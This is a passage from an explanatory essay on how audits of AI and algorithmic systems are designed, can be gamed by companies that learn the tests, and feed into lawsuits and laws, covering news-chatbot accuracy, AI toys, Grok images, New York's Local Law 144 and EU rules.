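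Professional judgement matters too. ChatGPT told the BBC that police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared the man convicted of the crime. The BBC's own article said that the new investigation began during the appeal. An automated grader might detect the wrong date but rate it as a minor error. The BBC journalist marked it as unfair to the police and likely to lead to a complaint.

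Standardising the questions also excludes errors on local stories from the headline figure of 45%. When the BBC asked why refuse workers in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity invented two quotations and altered a third, but this was a custom question, so the answer was not counted. The core questions had to concern stories that broadcasters in many countries had covered. Chatbots may well do better on those than on a council dispute, because they have more articles to draw on.

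Each broadcaster marked only the answers it had collected, so a higher error rate in one country could mean either that the chatbot performed worse there or that the newsroom marked more strictly. Project teams checked every issue that a journalist had marked as significant, which would catch marking that was too harsh but not marking that was too lenient. To separate the two explanations, the organisers could give all the newsrooms the same small batch of translated answers and compare their marks.

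A sensible division of labour would be for software to collect the answers and mark them first, and for local experts then to mark a random sample, including answers the software passed. Auditors could report results on the custom questions separately for each country, without ranking countries on them.

### When companies fix only what the audit tested

Repeating an audit creates another problem because companies learn what is in it. Raji and Buolamwini had not given any company the photographs used in the face-analysis re-audit, but the politicians' pictures were on public websites and the first paper explained how to assemble the set. A company could therefore rebuild it, and IBM made its own version of the test. As a result, the companies' systems may have improved more on these faces than on others. To check this, Raji and Buolamwini recommended using a second balanced set of different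 people. They also warned that companies might improve only for the groups and tasks in the audit.

Asking new questions each time is the simplest protection, but they may be easier or harder than the old ones. Keeping a fixed core of questions secret avoids this. NIST does something similar by running developers' algorithms on photographs that the government holds. Even then, a developer who submits repeated versions can learn from the scores. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reports that one company's latest algorithm ranked 178th in a category where its predecessor had been 289th. The rise may be entirely due to better software, but over many attempts a developer could also come to favour changes that happen to suit NIST's photographs.

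A secret core of questions works less well for news, because a question can become easier over time. In May 2025, several chatbots named Francis as pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. A year later, a chatbot would have had far more text about Leo to learn from, so a correct answer would not show that it had improved at handling recent events. An auditor would need to ask about something that had changed in the previous month.

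Comparison products help with both problems. Suppose an auditor tests two chatbots, A and B, but names only A in its first report and publishes some of the questions. A year later it repeats the published questions and the secret core, and adds new questions. These are the invented error rates:

| Questions | A, first round | A, second round | B, first round | B, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
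| Published | 30% | 8% | 30% | 25% |
| Secret core | 30% | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| New | not asked | 26% | not asked | 31% |

A's error rate fell by 22 points on the published questions but by only 10 on the secret ones, so more than half of the apparent gain did not carry over. B, which was not named, improved by 5 points, so about 5 of A's 10 points might be due to the audit. Both chatbots did 6 points worse on the new questions than on the secret core, which suggests that the new questions were harder. If only A had done worse on them, the auditor would have reason to suspect that its maker had learned the secret core.

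With only two products, the 5 points could have another cause, such as a model change that A's maker had already planned. Randomly assigning several products to each side would give stronger evidence. But leaving B out of the first report means the auditor keeps quiet about a known fault while B's users remain exposed to it, which would be hard to defend if the fault were dangerous. An auditor could shorten the delay by naming the companies in two randomly chosen groups, a few months apart, though a company in the second group might read the first report and start its repairs early, as Kairos could have done.

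## What audits change: products, lawsuits and laws

A company that repairs its product after an audit may have acted because of the audit, or it may have planned the repair already. The same doubt arises when buyers abandon a tool, when a regulator or court takes up the evidence, and when lawmakers make audits compulsory. Some kinds of evidence make it more likely that the audit was the cause:

| What happened | Evidence that the audit was the cause | Other possible causes |
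|---|---|---|
| The company changed the product | It fixed the exact fault soon after the report, and similar products that nobody had audited did not improve | A planned update, or news about real victims |
| Buyers turned away | They cited the findings when they cancelled | Price, or a better rival |
| A regulator or court acted | Its order relies on the auditors' results | Complaints, leaked documents or other studies |
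| Lawmakers required audits | They cited the findings, and the law addresses the same fault | A scandal, or a similar law elsewhere |

### A toy bear and an image generator

In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. Its researchers had tested AI toys by talking with them. One was Kumma, a teddy bear made by the company FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In longer conversations, it told the testers where to find knives and matches, and discussed sexual fetishes. Within days, OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models, and FoloToy stopped selling the bear and announced a safety review.

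Both companies acted quickly on the fault the testers had described, which is strong evidence that the audit caused the withdrawal. But FoloToy put the bear back on sale before the end of the month, and only a re-audit with new conversations could show whether it had become safer.

By contrast, the changes to Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, came before the audit. Around the new year, users used Grok to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. X limited the image tool to paying users on 9 January 2026, and on 14 January it announced a block on editing real people into revealing clothing. In *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, the D.C. Attorney General acknowledges that the company's measures appeared to have reduced the number of images. CCDH, the campaign group that tested ChatGPT with simulated teenagers,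 published its estimate of the scale of the problem on 22 January, too late to have caused those measures.

Other groups had raised concerns before CCDH did. The Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026) notes that fifteen groups asked for an investigation of the image tool in August 2025.

Public events can also determine when a company acts. Amazon suspended police use of its face-recognition service in June 2020, about two weeks after the police killing of George Floyd set off protests across the United States. More than a year earlier, an audit had found high error rates for darker-skinned women in Amazon's face-analysis software. The protests explain the timing of the suspension better than the audit does, though the audit gave Amazon's critics a good argument.

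Buyers' reactions are harder to trace because most contracts are private. The history of Epic's sepsis model suggests that buyers can be slow to respond. Four years after the University of Michigan's critical study, more than 100 health organisations still had the old version.

### What marked the audits that led to change

Birhane and colleagues looked for such effects across the whole field. They collected their 341 academic audits from computing conferences between 2018 and 2022, partly by reading the proceedings and partly by keyword search. Outside universities, they chose well-known examples: two newsrooms, six civil-society groups, three law firms, three consultancies and two government bodies. For each, they looked for documented effects in the audit reports and related news stories. They defined effects broadly, including press coverage of a neglected harm.

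They judged that journalists' audits had the most effect. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup, a newsroom that covers technology, had contributed to changes at Facebook, Amazon and Google, and to government action. Civil-society groups also had clear successes, often in court. For example, the ACLU won an order stopping Idaho from using an algorithm to cut support for people with developmental disabilities. The effects of academic audits were often unclear, with exceptions such as Gender Shades, after which the named companies improved their software.

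The more effective auditors tended to name a particular product, make specific demands, and work to reach the public, regulators and the people affected. Birhane and colleagues concluded that these choices mattered more than whether the auditor worked inside or outside the company, or tested before or after release. Academic auditors more often stopped at the measurement. Among abstracts of academic audits of products, models and algorithms, 32.5% contained some form of "bias", but only 14% contained "accountability".

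The survey describes successful audits better than it explains why they succeeded. Birhane and colleagues compared a broad collection of academic papers with a few newsrooms and campaign groups that are prominent partly because their work had effects. Even if one in ten audits led to change no matter who carried them out, a researcher who looked at every academic audit but only the most famous journalistic ones would find journalists far more successful. A fairer comparison would include every audit that newsrooms published in the same years and follow the academic and newsroom audits for equally long.

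### How audit findings enter a lawsuit

State attorneys general in the United States can sue companies that mislead consumers. An audit helps in these cases by letting the state compare what a company promised with what its product did. If a company claims its chatbot is safe for teenagers, repeated failures on plausible requests are evidence against that claim, even if the tests don't represent ordinary use.

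A complaint is only one side's account, though, and the findings in it may have changed on the way. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, draws on several audits:

| What Florida alleges | What the audit supports |
|---|---|
| About 45% of questions about world events put to chatbots, including ChatGPT, "produce errors and misrepresent news content" | The 45% is an average for four chatbots, raised by Gemini's 76%. ChatGPT's rate was 36%, and the figure includes poor sourcing as well as factual errors |
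| Chatbots, including ChatGPT, supported a depressed teenager's plan to stay in a bedroom for a month 90% of the time | The psychiatrist Andrew Clark tested ten chatbots, so this means nine of them. The complaint doesn't say how ChatGPT answered |
| "Every investigation" of teenagers' use of ChatGPT reaches the same result | The complaint supports this sentence with one report, CCDH's *Fake Friend*, in which 47% of the answers collected by API were not harmful |

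The news audit also dates from mid-2025, while Florida's own complaint lists GPT-5.5 as the flagship model by April 2026. None of this makes the lawsuit baseless, since Florida also relies on OpenAI's advertising and on records of conversations before several deaths. But OpenAI's lawyers will probably find the same weaknesses, and a figure for ChatGPT alone would have been easier to defend.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states share lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical. If several of these states cite the same finding, that counts as one use of the evidence and gives no extra reason to believe the finding. The states also had sources besides audits, including whistleblowers and OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face break-in.

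#### Oregon's case against OpenAI

Oregon followed on 17 November with a complaint under its Unlawful Trade Practices Act. According to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026), the state wants stronger safeguards and at least $2.035 billion. It alleges that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT as safe for children while knowing it was not. The attorney general, Dan Rayfield, told OPB that no specific incident in Oregon had prompted the case. Evidence from elsewhere, including outside tests, therefore matters more than it would in a case about a local victim.

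The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches "Keeping Kids Safe" Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026) refers to "multiple studies" of harmful messages to children. CCDH, which now calls itself the Center for Countering Digital Harm, was more specific, saying in a statement reported by Newsroom America that *Fake Friend* is helping Oregon's case. CCDH has an interest in presenting its work as influential, and its statement doesn't show how much weight Oregon gives the report or whether the state would have sued without it.

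Oregon also alleges that ChatGPT for Teens did not alert parents when a child asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. But Common Sense Media reported four alerts in its longer tests, though none in its separate alert experiment. Oregon may have other evidence, and rare or late alerts could still make OpenAI's promises misleading. A court would have to decide what OpenAI promised and how often the alerts failed.

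#### Virginia, Oregon and the count of Grok's images

On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon each sued several of Musk's companies over Grok. Willis (2026), a source other than CCDH, reports in *Virginia sues SpaceX, Grok for AI-generated, nonconsensual sexualized images* that Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, cited CCDH's estimates. CCDH estimated that Grok had posted about three million sexualised images on X in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children, and that nearly 30% of the images of children were still visible at least a week after being identified.

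CCDH's researchers wrote the requests used in its ChatGPT tests, but its Grok study counted images that real users had obtained, so it can show how common the harm was. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images and scaled up the results. It classed about 65% of the sample as sexualised, and chance could shift that figure by less than one percentage point because the sample was so large. The estimate for children rests on 101 images, so chance alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 images.

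The estimate depends more on the definition of "sexualised" than on chance. A private lawsuit filed the day after CCDH published, the *Class Action Complaint* (2026), cites both CCDH's estimate and a lower one from the New York Times. The newspaper conservatively estimated that at least 41% of 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised imagery of women. The two studies covered slightly different dates and counted different things, so their estimates don't conflict, and either would show a very large problem.

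The count is a finding, but much of the rest of the case is still allegation. As Rankin (2026) reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, Jones alleges that the companies deliberately removed standard safeguards to attract users to Grok. SpaceXSI, the Musk company responsible for Grok, blames "bad actors" and says it tightened protections promptly. The states would need internal messages and design documents to settle which account of the company's motives is right, because counting images can't do that.

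CCDH's count of three million images does not determine the penalty either. Virginia is seeking up to $2,500 per violation, according to *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (Blair and Lewis, 2026). The state would have to show how many violations of its own consumer law took place. CCDH counted images across the whole of X, so multiplying its count by $2,500, which gives $7.5 billion, would not establish what Virginia could recover.

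Baltimore had already sued over Grok in March under a city ordinance (City of Baltimore, *Complaint*, 2026), so cities as well as states can use such findings.

#### What a court can add

The Oregon and Virginia cases are weeks old, and no court has ruled on whether their evidence is sound. If the cases go ahead, both sides can question the researchers about how they chose their requests and graded the answers. Many US courts also consider a method's error rate before admitting expert testimony based on it. An audit with published requests and a record of how often graders agreed would be easier to defend in court than one with only a headline percentage.

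Lawsuits can also give outsiders evidence that an audit could not reach. A court can order a company to hand over relevant records, such as the number of parental alerts it sent and the crises it missed. Outsiders could use these records to estimate how often a problem found in a few test accounts affects real families, although the court may keep some of the records secret.

Many cases end in a settlement, and auditors can help write the terms. Metaxa told Penn Engineering about a human-rights lawyer who was negotiating with a social media platform over allegedly biased content filters. The platform had told the lawyer that it could neither reduce the bias nor track progress. Metaxa confirmed that the platform could do both, and described the tests the lawyer should request. After journalists investigated Facebook's advertising tools, the company agreed in a settlement with the US Justice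 Department to stop using one of them for housing adverts. Birhane and colleagues note that the consultancy Guidehouse became the outside reviewer under that settlement, so the journalists' work led to further audits.

### New York City's compulsory audits

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing on 5 July 2023, requires audits of some hiring software. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants for jobs in the city, or employees there for promotion.

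People often describe the law as covering any AI used in hiring, but its definition is much narrower. The tool must produce a score, classification or recommendation that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other factor
- uses the output to overrule conclusions reached in other ways

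Suppose a company's software ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter reads the CVs of the top 50. If the company says the ranking counts no more than the CV, it can argue that the law does not apply. The company decides for itself whether the law applies, and does not have to register or explain that decision to anyone.

An employer must have an independent auditor examine a covered tool no more than a year before using it. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The employer must then publish a summary on its website, including the data source, the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rates, and the impact ratios. It must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

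The auditor cannot have helped develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but one of those companies normally chooses and pays the auditor. The audit does not have to cover age or disability, and the auditor can leave out a racial or ethnic group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

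#### How few audits appeared

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check what 391 employers had published. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The 18 reports represent 4.6% of the 391 employers, but the compliance rate is unknown because nobody outside the companies knows how many used a covered tool. The rate could be anywhere from 4.6%, if all of them did, to 100%, if only those 18 did. The researchers called this "null compliance". A missing report may mean that the employer broke the law, used no covered tool, or decided that its tool fell outside the definition.

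The city's enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city department responsible for the law had received only two complaints about these tools. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The city's helpline also failed to direct 75% of the staff's test calls correctly.

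Enforcement that relies on complaints is poorly suited to this law, because applicants are supposed to learn about the software from a notice that the employer may not have provided.

The fines are up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts separately. A violation that continued for a year could therefore cost up to $546,500. But if an employer had only a 1% chance of being caught, the expected cost would be at most about $5,500, perhaps less than the price of an audit. Publishing the results could also be risky, because a poor ratio might help a rejected applicant sue.

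Metaxa's group has also examined the law. In July 2026, seven months after the comptroller's report, Metaxa told Penn Engineering that the law had "many limitations" but was "a start".

### Compulsory checks in the European Union

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission decides which platforms and search engines count as very large, and each of those must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, including its duty to assess and reduce risks such as harm to children.

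The auditor must give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the company has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or to justify not doing so. It must publish the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the report, though it can remove confidential information. The first reports appeared in late 2024, and the platforms designated first were due to publish their third round by the end of November 2026.

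These audits have stronger follow-up than New York's, but a platform still chooses and pays its auditor. The Act prohibits fees that depend on the result, limits the other work an auditor can do for the same client, and makes companies change auditors after ten years. The audits also focus on legal duties, so an auditor may find that a platform assessed its chatbot's risks properly without finding out how often the chatbot gives children dangerous advice.

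The EU's AI Act relies mostly on companies checking their own products. It treats hiring software as high-risk, so the maker will have to test it, document it and declare that it meets the requirements. For hiring, education and welfare tools, the maker can do this without an outside auditor. Some biometric systems, and AI in products such as medical devices, need approval from an independent body. The duties for uses such as hiring were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. They also agreed to postpone the duties for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

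Like New York's employers, a maker can sometimes decide that its tool is outside the rules, for example because the tool performs only a narrow procedural task. But the AI Act requires the maker to document that decision and register the system. A regulator can then ask for the maker's reasoning, whereas New York's law does not require employers to record theirs.

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act | AI Act, for hiring tools |
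|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the duty applies | The employer | The Commission | The maker, subject to review |
| Who checks | An outside auditor, paid by the employer or vendor | An outside auditor, paid by the platform | The maker |
| What the public can see | Selection or scoring rates and impact ratios | The audit report and the company's response | An entry in a public database |
| After a poor result | No action required | A published response to the recommendations | The maker must correct the system before selling it |

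### Do weak audits give cover to bad tools?

Critics fear that a weak audit may be worse than none, because a company can use a narrow result to reassure buyers about things the audit did not test. Raji and colleagues warn that vague audits can become "cheap talk", as some ratings of companies' social responsibility have. They cite the face-recognition company Clearview AI, which claimed "100%" accuracy for all demographic groups on a test that it said followed the ACLU's method. Even if that were true, the result would not address legal complaints about how Clearview collected people's photographs.

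Birhane and colleagues report that HireVue, a hiring-software company, set the scope of its own audit and was then criticized for misrepresenting the results. HireVue stopped using facial analysis, but only after a privacy group had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission. The complaint may have influenced that decision more than the audit did.

Supporters of weak audit laws can reply that even a limited audit requirement creates records. Researchers can compare the published ratios, journalists can ask why a company has published none, and lawmakers can see which parts of the law to strengthen. Companies also get used to keeping the data that a stricter audit would need.

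New York's experience gives only limited support to the fear that audits will falsely reassure people, because most of the 391 employers had not published one. The few published audits could still mislead, since a good ratio doesn't show whether a tool discriminates by age or disability, or whether it identifies good workers. But failure to publish was the more common problem, and the narrow definition gave employers a lawful-sounding explanation for it.

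The argument about records holds up somewhat better, though its supporters might not expect that the most useful records came from outsiders who checked compliance. Students counted the missing reports, and the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems where the city had found one. They could do this because the law had set a requirement to check against. There are still too few reports to judge whether hiring tools in the city have become fairer.

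Their results also suggest an inexpensive fix. The city could require every large employer to file a short annual statement listing its hiring software and explaining why each tool is or isn't covered. Inspectors could then check a random sample of employers, including some that answered "not covered".
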